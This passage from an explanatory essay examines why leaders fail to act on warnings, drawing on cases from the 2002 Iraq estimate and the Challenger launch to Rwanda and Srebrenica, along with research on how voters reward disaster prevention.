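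A decision to send large forces could depend on whether the chance was 20 or 80 per cent. Kent and a colleague drew up a table matching a few expressions to odds. They reserved "possible" for events whose likelihood analysts could not estimate, and ruled out phrases such as "serious possibility".

In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to choose the percentage that each expression of likelihood conveyed.

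| Expression | Kent's odds | Analysts' most common answer | Policy officers' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of their most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | about 93% | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | about 75% | 75% | 70% | 90% |
| Probably not | about 30% | 20% | 20% | 85% |
| Possibly | none | 50% | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | ruled out | 60% | 70% | 49% |

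Policy officers tended to choose slightly lower figures than analysts, usually by 5 or 10 points where they differed, except for "serious possibility." The larger problem was that people within each group disagreed about the vaguer expressions.

Kent's opponents, whom he called "poets", replied that many readers would miss precise meanings however carefully analysts chose their words. Later research partly supports them. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers of climate reports took expressions such as "very likely" as closer to even odds than the scientists intended. Printing the numbers beside the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning. In the road-salting experiments, people also made better decisions when they knew the probability.

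Analysts can also sound surer than they are. In *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, Kesselman (2008) studied the main judgements in American estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s. The most common word he examined was "will", with more than 700 uses. People in Wark's survey most often took "will" to mean 100 per cent, although a phrase such as "will probably" is more cautious.

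### Iraq's weapons in 2002

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. The United States invaded the following March, and its inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

People who think the estimate was politicised point to the order of events. Vice President Dick Cheney said publicly in August that there was "no doubt" Iraq had such weapons, and the agencies then wrote the estimate in a few weeks. Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence officer for the region, later argued that the administration used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made, and that analysts knew which conclusions it would welcome.

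Jervis rejects political pressure as the explanation for the mistaken estimate. He thinks the analysts made real errors, but that correcting them would have made the estimate less certain, not reversed it. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that no analyst it interviewed admitted to changing a judgement under pressure. This is weak evidence, because people may not notice subtle pressure or want to admit it. Stronger evidence comes from France and Germany, whose governments opposed the war but whose intelligence services also suspected that Iraq had banned weapons. However, Western services shared some of their sources, so their conclusions were not fully independent.

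Pillar and Jervis can both be largely right, because an administration can misuse an estimate without having caused the estimate's central mistake. Jervis also thinks a more accurate account of the evidence would probably not have stopped the war.

Even without political pressure, the estimate was too confident. A former manager of such estimates, reviewing Betts's later book *Enemies of Intelligence* in The American Interest, writes that this one sounded much too certain because its managers had kept out the usual hedging. Betts thought the estimate drew the proper conclusion from the evidence available in 2002. The reviewer adds that confidence in it should have weakened each day that United Nations inspectors found nothing.

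How much the empty searches should have weakened the belief that Iraq had weapons depends on how well Iraq could hide them. Suppose an analyst begins 90 per cent sure that the weapons exist, and that if they do, each search has an independent 5 per cent chance of finding them. After 50 empty searches, the analyst should be only about 41 per cent sure. If Iraq hid the weapons so well that each search had only a 1 per cent chance, the analyst should still be about 84 per cent sure. A strong belief in Iraqi deception therefore made the inspectors' results seem much less informative. The inspectors returned only in late November, so their results could not have changed the October estimate, but they could have changed leaders' minds before March.

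### Ukraine in 2022

The Iraq estimate damaged the reputation of American and British intelligence, and 19 years later both countries needed allies to believe an alarming forecast. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) describes how American agencies told the White House in October 2021 that Russia was probably planning a major attack on Ukraine. Russian units had stayed in Belarus after an exercise, and later moved medical supplies, including blood, towards the border. Journalists could follow the build-up on commercial satellite images.

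The American and British governments also published secret intelligence on a scale that NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on government communication, calls unprecedented. In January 2022 they accused Russia of recruiting former Ukrainian officials to take over the government. Publishing such plans in advance made it harder for Russia to deny them.

The allies largely agreed about the troops but not about what President Putin meant to do with them. Estonia's foreign intelligence service judged that Russian forces would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February. French military intelligence thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. It was right about the cost but wrongly assumed that this would deter Putin, and it accepted the warning only on the evening before the attack. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence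 service was in Ukraine for talks when the invasion began. American officials had also hurt their credibility by suggesting dates for an invasion, including 20 January and 16 February, that passed without one.

President Zelensky and his closest advisers thought an invasion would be irrational. Ukrainian planners expected the main attack in the eastern region of Donbas and thought the forces north of Kyiv were a diversion. Russian troops in the north initially outnumbered the defenders by 12 to 1. Zelensky also feared that public alarm would make people flee and wreck the economy. By Ukrainian estimates, the invasion scare cost more than $15 billion. His public calm is therefore poor evidence of how much danger he saw, but it left Ukraine less prepared. His army commander wanted to mobilise faster but met political resistance.

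The warning still helped. Gustafson and colleagues credit it with strengthening the case for sending Ukraine anti-tank weapons before the invasion and giving governments time to prepare sanctions. A former American defence intelligence officer complains in The Cipher Brief that the most consequential sanctions and most of the arms came only after Russia attacked. The complaint is too harsh about sanctions, because threatening them does less to deter an invasion if they have already been imposed.

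The delay in sending arms is harder to defend, and the analysts may share the blame. They correctly predicted the invasion but expected Kyiv to fall within days, and a government has less reason to send heavy weapons to an army it expects to collapse. Critics have argued that overestimating the Russian army delayed Western arms.

Putin's intelligence services had a worse relationship with their leader. Shortly before the war, he humiliated the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service on television until the man endorsed his policy. After the invasion went badly, Putin reportedly dismissed more than 150 intelligence officers for sending him overly optimistic reports. Gustafson and colleagues infer that the services had told Putin what he already believed, that Ukraine would give way easily.

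### What helps leaders use a correct warning

Regular contact before a crisis appears to help. Under President Eisenhower, intelligence estimates went into the briefing books for planned National Security Council meetings, so policy officials had good reason to read them and tell analysts what they needed. Davis thinks analysts had fewer chances for this kind of exchange under President Kennedy, who made decisions less formally. In 2021, intelligence assessments reached President Biden about four months before Russia invaded Ukraine, which left time to prepare arms, sanctions and public statements.

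Leaders also find it easier to act on a warning when they can respond without abandoning a policy. Biden could publish intelligence and send light weapons while continuing to negotiate. Truman would have had to give up unifying Korea, and Zelensky thought visible preparations would cause the panic he was trying to avoid. Analysts can help by following Kendall's advice and setting out partial measures, such as quietly moving supplies or halting an advance while diplomats test a threat.

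But leaders are more likely to use any warning, even a wrong one, when they are in close contact with analysts and the response is convenient. The mistaken Iraq estimate suited an administration that already wanted to act. For leaders to favour correct warnings, analysts need enough independence to disagree with them, and leaders need to see the odds, the quality of the evidence and any dissent. Kent's original compromise of separate organisations in constant contact comes closest to this. Sharing evidence works better for showing what an adversary can do than what it intends. Satellite images could show the French where Russia's troops were, but not whether Putin would accept the consequences of using them.

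## Why organisations and voters under-reward prevention

A leader can believe a warning, understand the odds and still be better off doing nothing. Prevention has certain and immediate drawbacks, and the leader who orders it takes the blame for them. The benefit is hard to see when prevention works, and it may come years after the leader has left office.

### The official's payoff problem

Suppose a governor is deciding whether to strengthen a city's flood defences. The work would cost the public 10 units and reduce the damage from a major flood from 100 units to 20. The chance of such a flood is 5 per cent during the governor's term and 20 per cent under a successor. The governor's own losses would be in political standing: 4 units for raising taxes to fund the work, 40 for a flood in an unprotected city, and 10 for a flood in a protected one.

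| | Flood in this term (5%) | Flood under a successor (20%) | No flood (75%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public's loss if the governor acts | 30 | 30 | 10 | 15 |
| Public's loss if the governor waits | 100 | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Governor's loss from acting | 14 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Governor's loss from waiting | 40 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Waiting is better for the governor but worse for the public. Acting is worthwhile for the public if the chance of a flood is above 12.5 per cent, and for the governor if it is above about 13 per cent. These thresholds are almost the same. The conflict arises because the governor is in office for only a short time and so faces a 5 per cent chance of a flood, while the public faces a 25 per cent chance.

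The governor has even less reason to act if voters reward relief. If generous aid after a flood in the unprotected city cut the governor's loss from 40 to 20, acting would benefit the governor only if the chance of a flood this term were above 40 per cent. But a flood forecast for tomorrow would fall within the term, so the governor would have a strong reason to order whatever protection was still possible. This may be one reason leaders respond better to tactical than to strategic warning.

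The numbers are invented, and many officials care about more than their standing. But researchers have tested whether voters create incentives like these.

### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared votes and federal disaster spending within each of more than 3,000 American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, allowing for national swings, disaster damage and the county's previous vote. Where relief spending rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote. Relief won votes only when the money went directly to individuals. Preparedness spending, such as flood control and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on the vote.

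They then estimated that a 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, went with a 0.105 per cent fall in damage in the next cycle, about $49.4 million. That is a saving of $7.37 for each dollar spent. If later cycles are counted, with the benefits shrinking by about a third each time, the total saving is about $15 per dollar. Yet between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

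The $15 figure is often repeated but uncertain. Given the study's margin of error, a dollar could have saved anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 in the first cycle. The $15 figure is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list would probably save less. Even the low estimate would justify more spending, though, if the next project were not much worse than the average one.

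The voting results also complicate the payoff table. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes than longer ones, and voters did not reward the party in power when a disaster followed earlier preparedness. Neither the politicians who invest in prevention nor their successors seem to get credit for it.

Voters may under-reward prevention because they do not know what governments spend on it. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69 per cent would prioritise prevention over relief, while 20 per cent preferred relief. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

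These respondents knew exactly what each governor had done, which real voters rarely do, so the survey is compatible with Healy and Malhotra's results. Respondents also didn't have to pay the imaginary tax rise they favoured. Gilens and colleagues therefore looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 9 of the 11 disaster preparedness measures that state legislatures put on the ballot. This 82 per cent approval rate is close to the usual 75 per cent for measures referred by legislatures. The sample is tiny, and supporters sometimes held the vote soon after a disaster, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that voters dislike paying for prevention.

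Voters may also doubt that prevention will work. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) asked people in a flood-prone part of southern Malawi to choose between imaginary parliamentary candidates. They rewarded relief efforts more than preparedness efforts, but when told that preparedness had reduced the damage, they valued it about as much as effective relief. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, use a mathematical model to show that even fully rational voters might punish spending on prevention. Hartmann explains that voters in the model cannot tell whether a project is needed or whether a corrupt politician will profit from it. Hartmann found no evidence that fear of corruption explained the Malawian answers, and American respondents did not find it a persuasive reason to prefer relief.

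Part of the problem may therefore lie in what politicians believe about voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief on a survey of the public and state legislators, reports that voters wanted more spending on both preparedness and relief, but legislators were more willing to pay for relief. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, told officials that a backlash is unlikely if a project is bipartisan and not wasteful and they explain why it is needed.

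Publicity may make voters more likely to reward prevention. In the late 1990s, an American programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and residents in preparing for disasters. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those counties between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere, although Healy and Malhotra could not rule out other causes. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was credited with limiting the damage from that earthquake.

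### Turner on the incubation of disasters

People inside organisations also face pressure to avoid the immediate cost of prevention, and over time this can change what they regard as dangerous. The British sociologist Barry Turner studied how such changes build up by examining public inquiries into three disasters. His paper *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976) identified common features, including rigid institutional beliefs, distracting "decoy" problems and neglect of complaints from outsiders. One of the disasters was at Aberfan in Wales, where local council officials had written to the National Coal Board about the danger a waste tip posed to a school. In October 1966 the tip slid onto the school and nearby houses, killing 144 people, 116 of them children.

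In a 1978 book, Turner called the long period before a disaster, when people miss or misread warning signs, "incubation". He studied only periods that ended in disaster, so we cannot tell from his cases how often organisations ignore complaints and come to no harm.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had seen damaged O-rings after earlier flights. In a 1985 memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, one of them, Roger Boisjoly, warned that without immediate action "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight".

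On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. In a telephone conference that evening, they advised NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. After that flight, Boisjoly had found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. Cold rubber is stiffer and seals more slowly, which Boisjoly compared to plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge.

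But gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C), and Boisjoly had no data to quantify the risk. The discussion left out the records of flights without damage, which would have provided stronger evidence. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or colder had shown heat damage or leaks, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300.

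George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, challenged the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting. Then a senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation.

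Lund later explained the change to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were safe, but that evening its engineers had to show that the boosters were unsafe, so a lack of data became a reason to launch rather than to wait. The engineers could hardly have met that standard, because even if the cold had created an intolerable 10 per cent chance of disaster, the joint would still have held nine times out of ten.

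The officials with final authority over the launch did not know about the dispute because Marshall's shuttle project manager decided not to tell them. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. This was a Type A failure at their level, and a Type B failure among the managers at Marshall and Thiokol who heard the warning and overrode it.

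### Vaughan on mistake and misconduct

After working through the original records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the Challenger launch was "a mistake, not misconduct" (Vaughan, 1997, *Targets for Firefighting Safety*). Many people had concluded that NASA's managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule, and she had begun with similar assumptions. She explains the launch by what she calls the normalisation of deviance. Engineers and managers found unexpected O-ring damage, analysed it and decided that it was acceptable, partly because a second ring would serve as a backup. That decision became the precedent for accepting more damage after the next flight. Each step looked minor, and nobody noticed how far the standard had moved.

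The danger signs were also less clear at the time. Damage-free flights followed damaged ones, which suggested that the repairs had worked. The engineers thought the cold of January 1985 was a freak event. By the middle of that year erosion occurred on every flight, and they took its regularity as evidence that they understood it. The engineers who objected to the *Challenger* launch had recommended going ahead with earlier flights.

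The schedule still mattered in Vaughan's account, but it affected everyone, including the engineers, who rushed to finish their charts before NASA began fuelling. The charts contradicted each other, and one included data suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F. In NASA's engineering culture, engineers had to back their arguments with numbers, but Boisjoly's strongest evidence was what he had seen. When Marshall's managers asked for further comments after the private discussion, nobody at Thiokol spoke. The engineers did not know that a senior Marshall official had already begun listing the people to call to cancel the launch.

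NASA could have launched that afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F, so managers who believed the morning was unsafe had an easy alternative. This is strong evidence against a deliberate gamble. But Vaughan's claim that the managers followed every launch rule does not excuse the decision. Under those rules, Mulloy had been able to impose a formal restriction on launches because of the O-rings and then waive it for six flights in a row without his superiors knowing. The payoff problem can therefore arise without anyone consciously putting the schedule before safety. The drawbacks of delay were visible, so people demanded better evidence for delaying than for launching.

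### Nevado del Ruiz in 1985

Two months before the *Challenger* launch, an eruption of the Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz killed about 23,000 people. Most of them lived in the town of Armero, which stood where a mudflow in 1845 had killed about 1,000. The volcano had shown signs of unrest for a year. On 7 October 1985, Colombia's geological agency issued a preliminary hazard map showing Armero in the path of mudflows, which form when an eruption melts the ice on a summit. Some politicians and business leaders called the warnings alarmist.

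On the afternoon of 13 November, ash fell on Armero and residents were told to stay calm. The main eruption began shortly after nine that evening. The mud took more than two hours to arrive, and higher ground was within walking distance, but no effective evacuation order reached the town.

The volcanologist Barry Voight concluded in a 1990 study of the disaster that the authorities had been unwilling to bear the economic and political consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm. Their reluctance is understandable, because leaving in October would have meant housing some 29,000 people for weeks or months when the volcano might not erupt. But waiting makes sense only if a last-minute evacuation can work, and that would have required observers upstream with radios, an agreed alarm and a rehearsed route to the hills. The authorities could have put these in place without deciding whether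 the volcano would erupt, and for far less than it would have cost to empty the town. Similar arrangements have saved people elsewhere.

### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004 emergency officials in Louisiana spent five days working through an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, the surge went over the levees of New Orleans, and planners estimated that the storm would kill tens of thousands of people. Thirteen months later, on 29 August 2005, Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80 per cent of the city and killed nearly 1,400 people, according to a later official count.

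The exercise dealt mainly with rescue, shelter and medical care after landfall, and the plans were still unfinished when Katrina hit. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which had paid for the exercise, reportedly postponed a follow-up workshop because it lacked a small sum for travel. Warnings prompted about a million people to leave the area before the storm. But the mayor did not order everyone out of New Orleans until less than a day before landfall, and tens of thousands of people, many without cars, stayed behind.

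Better planning in 2004 could have provided buses and faster rescues, but it could not have fixed the levees in time. Some floodwalls broke before the water reached their tops, which the exercise had not assumed. Congress had expanded the levee system after Hurricane Betsy in 1965, but according to Healy and Malhotra the completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008. Eight presidents held office between Betsy and Katrina, and each could leave the work to the next without much political damage.

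Katrina also raised public support for prevention, at least for a while. In 2006 California's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control, with 64 per cent in favour. In New Orleans that year, 30 per cent of residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2 per cent named flood protection as their top concern. The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because the first figure counts residents' top two priorities and the second counts only their top one.

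### Predictable surprises

Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, who study decision-making and negotiation, use the term "predictable surprise" for an event that catches people unprepared although they already had the information needed to foresee it. Their 2004 book *Predictable Surprises* gives six characteristics:

- leaders know that a problem exists and will not solve itself;
- members of the organisation can see it getting worse;
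- fixing it would cost a lot now, while the benefits would come later;
- the cost of acting is certain, while the loss it would avoid is uncertain but probably much larger;
- people prefer to keep things as they are;
- a small, vocal group benefits from inaction and resists change.

New Orleans fits most of these criteria well, and an observer could have shown this before August 2005. The levees were unfinished, the land was sinking, and officials had rehearsed for such a flood. *Challenger* fits badly if Vaughan is right that the people responsible for the boosters had persuaded themselves the problem was under control. Hindsight bias affects the first criterion most, so anyone applying it needs documents written before the event.

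Bazerman applied the criteria in advance to climate change in a 2006 paper, but they are much better at finding neglected problems than at predicting disasters. A government with hundreds of ageing bridges, dams and hospitals could find that many of them met all six criteria, yet most of those would not fail in the next ten years. Only the fourth criterion concerns how likely and how large the loss is, and applying it requires already having decided that the loss is "probably much larger", which is what people arguing over a warning usually disagree about. An official choosing between the dams and the hospitals would still need a probability and a cost for each.

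## When the danger falls on others: Rwanda and Srebrenica

The governor in the flood example would lose votes if the city flooded. A leader who ignores a warning of a massacre abroad may lose nothing, because the victims cannot vote in that leader's elections. But sending soldiers to prevent the massacre endangers people whose families can vote in those elections. In George and Holl's terms, the rewards and costs of recognising the signal make leaders less receptive to warnings of harm to foreigners than to warnings of an attack on their own country.

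### What "lack of political will" means

Campbell and Meier (2007) argue in *Deciding to Prevent Violent Conflict* that "lack of political will", the usual explanation for such failures, describes inaction more than it explains it. They treat missing will as a symptom of personal, professional and political pressures. Three of these are useful to separate: how much a government cares about the outcome (its interests), what it would lose by acting, and what the law allows the people on the spot to do (their mandate).

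The cost-loss rule shows how interests change the response to a warning. Suppose sending troops would cost a government 10 units and, if a massacre is coming, prevent 1,000 units of harm. A government that counted this harm in full should act if the chance of a massacre were above 1 per cent. One that gave harm to foreigners a twentieth of the weight would need a chance above 20 per cent, so it would keep asking for better evidence, which might persuade it to act. One that gave such harm less than a hundredth of the weight would not act even if the massacre were certain, so better intelligence would not change its decision.

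Mandates can stop peacekeepers from acting even when they believe a warning. But the governments that write the mandate are often reluctant to pay for a larger mission, so a narrow mandate may reflect their weak interest in stopping the danger. When several governments could act, each can also wait for another to go first.

### Dallaire's cable of January 1994

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda organised the killing of at least 500,000 people, mostly from the Tutsi minority. The United Nations already had about 2,500 peacekeepers in the country, commanded by a Canadian general, Roméo Dallaire. Their mission, known as UNAMIR, was to oversee a peace agreement between the Hutu-dominated government and Tutsi-led rebels, the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF).

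*Request for Protection of Informant* (Dallaire, 1994), a cable sent to New York on 11 January, passed on the claims of a trainer in the Interahamwe, the ruling party's militia. The informant said that the militia had 1,700 trained men spread around the capital, Kigali. He said he had been ordered to register all the city's Tutsi, and he suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. He claimed his men could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes. He also said the militia planned to kill some Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its contingent, the backbone of the UN force. He offered to reveal a cache of at least 135 weapons if the UN protected him and his family.

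Dallaire told New York that he intended to act within 36 hours. He asked for guidance on how to protect the informant, not for permission to raid the cache. He also wrote that the informant's change of heart was suspiciously sudden and that he could not fully rule out a trap.

Iqbal Riza, deputy to the head of UN peacekeeping, Kofi Annan, drafted the reply, which went out the same evening in Annan's name. It ordered the mission not to act until it had clear guidance. According to the UN's 1999 independent inquiry, the mission's civilian head, Jacques-Roger Booh-Booh, answered that the prime minister designate had total confidence in the informant, who had to distribute the weapons within 24 to 48 hours. New York then refused the raid as beyond the mission's mandate. It told Booh-Booh and the force commander to take the information to President Juvénal Habyarimana, on the assumption that he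 knew nothing of the militia's activities, and to brief the Belgian, French and American ambassadors. New York's overriding concern was to avoid anything that "might lead to the use of force and unanticipated repercussions".

The officials had grounds for their reading of the mandate. The peace agreement had called for a force that would help recover illegal weapons, but the Security Council left that task out when it created UNAMIR on 5 October 1993. Eighteen American soldiers had been killed in a battle in Mogadishu, the capital of Somalia, in the two days before that vote. *The Rwanda "Genocide Fax"* (Dobbs, 2014) quotes Dallaire's aide, who blamed the caution in New York on a "Somalia syndrome".

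They also had some reason to doubt the informant, Jean-Pierre Turatsinze. A Belgian military intelligence analyst dismissed his information about weapons as unreliable, although the French embassy called his account plausible. The international tribunal for Rwanda later accepted that the army had armed and trained the militia. But its judges were not convinced that the purpose at that stage was to exterminate the Tutsi rather than to prepare for renewed war with the RPF.

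The doubts of UN officials in New York do not justify their decision to have the president told. On the evening of 12 January, Turatsinze took a peacekeeper into the ruling party's headquarters and showed him about 50 rifles, so the mission could check at least part of his story without a raid. Telling President Habyarimana alerted the people Turatsinze had accused. Habyarimana promised to investigate but never reported back, and Booh-Booh heard that the head of the ruling party had responded by speeding up the distribution of weapons.

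A raid would probably not have prevented the genocide, though Dallaire believed it might have. The government had imported about 20,000 rifles and 500,000 machetes in two years, and most of the killers used machetes and other simple weapons. In 2004 Dallaire told the tribunal that his superiors had forbidden such operations because the UN "was not in the business of providing protection", according to The Washington Times (2004). UN headquarters did let the peacekeepers support searches by the Rwandan police, but the police tipped off the extremists. By mid-March the searches had produced 16 weapons and 100 grenades.

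Reinforcing the mission would have addressed the danger more directly. Belgium asked for more troops and a stronger mandate early in 1994, but the United States and Britain blocked the idea, citing the expense and the risk to peacekeepers. On 23 February Dallaire reported death squad target lists and warned that any spark could have catastrophic consequences. Meanwhile, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali was threatening to withdraw UNAMIR unless Habyarimana formed the agreed transitional government. This threat gave him little leverage over extremists who, if the informant was right, wanted the Belgian troops to leave.

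### The withdrawal in April

On 6 April someone shot down Habyarimana's plane, and within an hour the Presidential Guard was setting up roadblocks in Kigali. The next day Rwandan soldiers murdered the prime minister and ten Belgian peacekeepers who had been sent to protect her. Belgium then withdrew its troops, as the informant had said the militia wanted, and lobbied other governments to end the whole mission. On 11 April Belgian peacekeepers left a school where about 2,000 people had taken refuge with them, and the soldiers and militiamen waiting outside massacred many of those people.

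French, Belgian and Italian troops meanwhile flew in to rescue foreigners. On 9 April UN headquarters told Dallaire that he could exceed his mandate if this was essential to evacuating foreign nationals, although he could still fight only in self-defence. Evacuating people is much easier than stopping a massacre, but the instruction shows that officials treated the mandate as flexible when foreigners were in danger.

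On 21 April the Security Council voted unanimously to cut UNAMIR to about 270 troops. American diplomats had at first insisted on a complete withdrawal. Nigeria preferred reinforcement but said there was no political will for it, and British diplomats, citing Somalia, said it was not feasible. Eight days later Boutros-Ghali, who now estimated that 200,000 people had died, asked the Council to reconsider. It authorised 5,500 troops on 17 May. In the weeks before that vote, Boutros-Ghali had been waiting for African governments to offer soldiers, while they waited to learn how large the force would be and who would pay for it. The full force arrived months after the killing had ended.

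The United Nations (1999) inquiry blamed poor analysis as well as a lack of resources and political will. UN officials and Council members kept trying to restore a ceasefire between two armies while one side was also exterminating civilians, which the inquiry called a damaging error of judgement. Belgium, France and the United States had received UNAMIR's warnings since January, but UN officials had not given the whole Council the same detail. Some of its temporary members learned from charities and campaign groups that the killing was genocide, so for them the failure was partly Type A.

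The Atlantic Monthly (2001) reports that officials in Washington decided early on not to send American troops, and that the killing never received the top-level attention it deserved. The Foreign Service Journal (2019) describes a meeting in late May at which senior officials discussed what colour to paint the armoured vehicles they were lending to the UN. Officials had ruled out the main option for a rescue, sending troops, before considering what it might achieve.

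### Kuperman's objection

Drawing on a conference of senior military officers, Feil (1998) concluded in the report *Preventing Genocide* that 5,000 well-equipped troops could have changed the outcome in Rwanda if they had arrived between 7 and 21 April. Dallaire, who wrote the foreword, maintained that governments could have prevented the killings if they had been willing to accept the costs.

Kuperman, in *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention*, calls this a myth. He estimates that the killers had murdered perhaps 250,000 Tutsi by 21 April, half of the eventual total. Early news reports described a civil war, concentrated on Kigali and greatly underestimated the deaths, so he thinks President Clinton could not have known of a nationwide genocide until about 20 April. Rwanda is landlocked, and a large American force would have needed about 40 days to arrive in full by air. His estimates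 for three operations ordered at that point are:

| Operation | Ground troops | When mass killing would have stopped | Tutsi lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupy the whole country | about 15,000 | 15–25 May | 125,000 (25%) |
| Protect the south and west, away from the war | 6,000 | 11 May, in that zone only | 100,000 (20%) |
| Air power alone | none | uncertain | 75,000 (15%) |

The historian Alison Des Forges, who investigated the genocide for Human Rights Watch, disputed both Kuperman's dates and his choice of options. In *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda* (2000), she argued that American officials knew within two days that extremists had seized power and that soldiers were killing Tutsi both in and outside the capital. Some of them also knew of a January CIA study that had predicted half a million deaths if violence resumed. Kuperman replied that this was the worst of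 three scenarios in a low-level paper, and that Des Forges herself had not mentioned genocide in a newspaper article on 17 April.

On Kuperman's timetable, an American division ordered in on 8 April would not have stopped the killing in the countryside until between about 3 and 13 May. Most of the large massacres were over by the end of April, so even then the division would have come too late for most of the victims. The date on which Clinton could have known about the genocide therefore matters less than it seems.

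Des Forges has a stronger argument about the troops who were already there. UNAMIR had more than 2,000 soldiers in Rwanda, and the evacuation force added about 1,000. She cites Belgian military records of cases in which peacekeepers who were allowed to use their weapons deterred killers. Angry telephone calls from foreign governments twice led the organisers to halt attacks on a Kigali hotel that sheltered hundreds of Tutsi. Kuperman answers that Hutu forces in the capital outnumbered the evacuation troops five to one, and that large massacres continued for three months despite repeated international condemnation and sanctions.

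They also disagree about how the killers would have reacted. Kuperman's figures assume that outsiders could have slowed the killing only by force. In the magazine Reason's summary of his argument, the killers might even have hurried to finish and to eliminate witnesses if they had seen a rescue coming. Human Rights Watch found that the organisers used two weeks of international inaction to persuade hesitant Rwandans that they would succeed, which suggests that a firm early response would have slowed the killing. Both effects are plausible, since the extremists generally avoided open massacres where foreigners were watching, and militias sped up their killing as the RPF advanced.

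Kuperman's objection refutes the claim that 5,000 troops sent after 6 April would have prevented the genocide, but it does not excuse the response, and he never said it did. By his count, about 300,000 Tutsi were still alive in late April, when the facts were public, and half of them later died. He also thinks that roughly 3,500 extra soldiers with armoured vehicles and a stronger mandate might have averted the genocide if they had arrived before April.

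Rwanda was therefore mainly a failure to respond. Before April, governments had strategic warning of organised mass killing but refused the reinforcements that offered the best chance of preventing it. From late April they knew what was happening and still took weeks to act. The two weeks in between were partly a failure of foresight, because many observers outside Rwanda, including some trying to raise the alarm, did not grasp how far and how fast the killing had spread.

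### What people knew before Srebrenica fell

In April 1993 the Security Council declared Srebrenica, a besieged Muslim town in eastern Bosnia, a "safe area", and it later gave UN troops a mandate to deter attacks on the town. A lightly armed Dutch battalion was there when Bosnian Serb forces attacked on 6 July 1995. They took the town on 11 July and murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys over the following days.

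Governments had a good deal of intelligence that Serb forces might attack the eastern safe areas. Those forces had already attacked the safe areas of Goražde and Bihać, and had seized a Dutch observation post at Srebrenica in early June. Other reports suggested that no attack was near, and no evidence has emerged that any outside government knew of a plan to capture the whole enclave. The Serb leadership apparently authorised the capture of the town only on 9 July, after its troops had met little resistance. Governments therefore had strategic warning, but no tactical warning of the town's capture until the attack was under way.

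The Dutch relied on air power. In the United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), Annan, by then secretary-general, set out what happened to their requests for it:

- On 6 July Serb forces attacked an observation post, and the Dutch asked for close air support, meaning strikes on the forces attacking them. Their superiors discouraged the request.
- On 8 July superiors discouraged another request, and the Serbs overran the post.
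- On 9 July the UN ordered the Dutch to block the road into the town and warned the Serbs that it would use air power if they attacked this position.
- On 10 July the Serbs ignored the warning, and the UN commander put off using aircraft.
- On 11 July there was confusion over whether and how the Dutch had made their request. Two Dutch aircraft finally dropped bombs that afternoon, as the town was falling. The UN called off further attacks after the Serbs threatened to kill Dutch soldiers they had captured.

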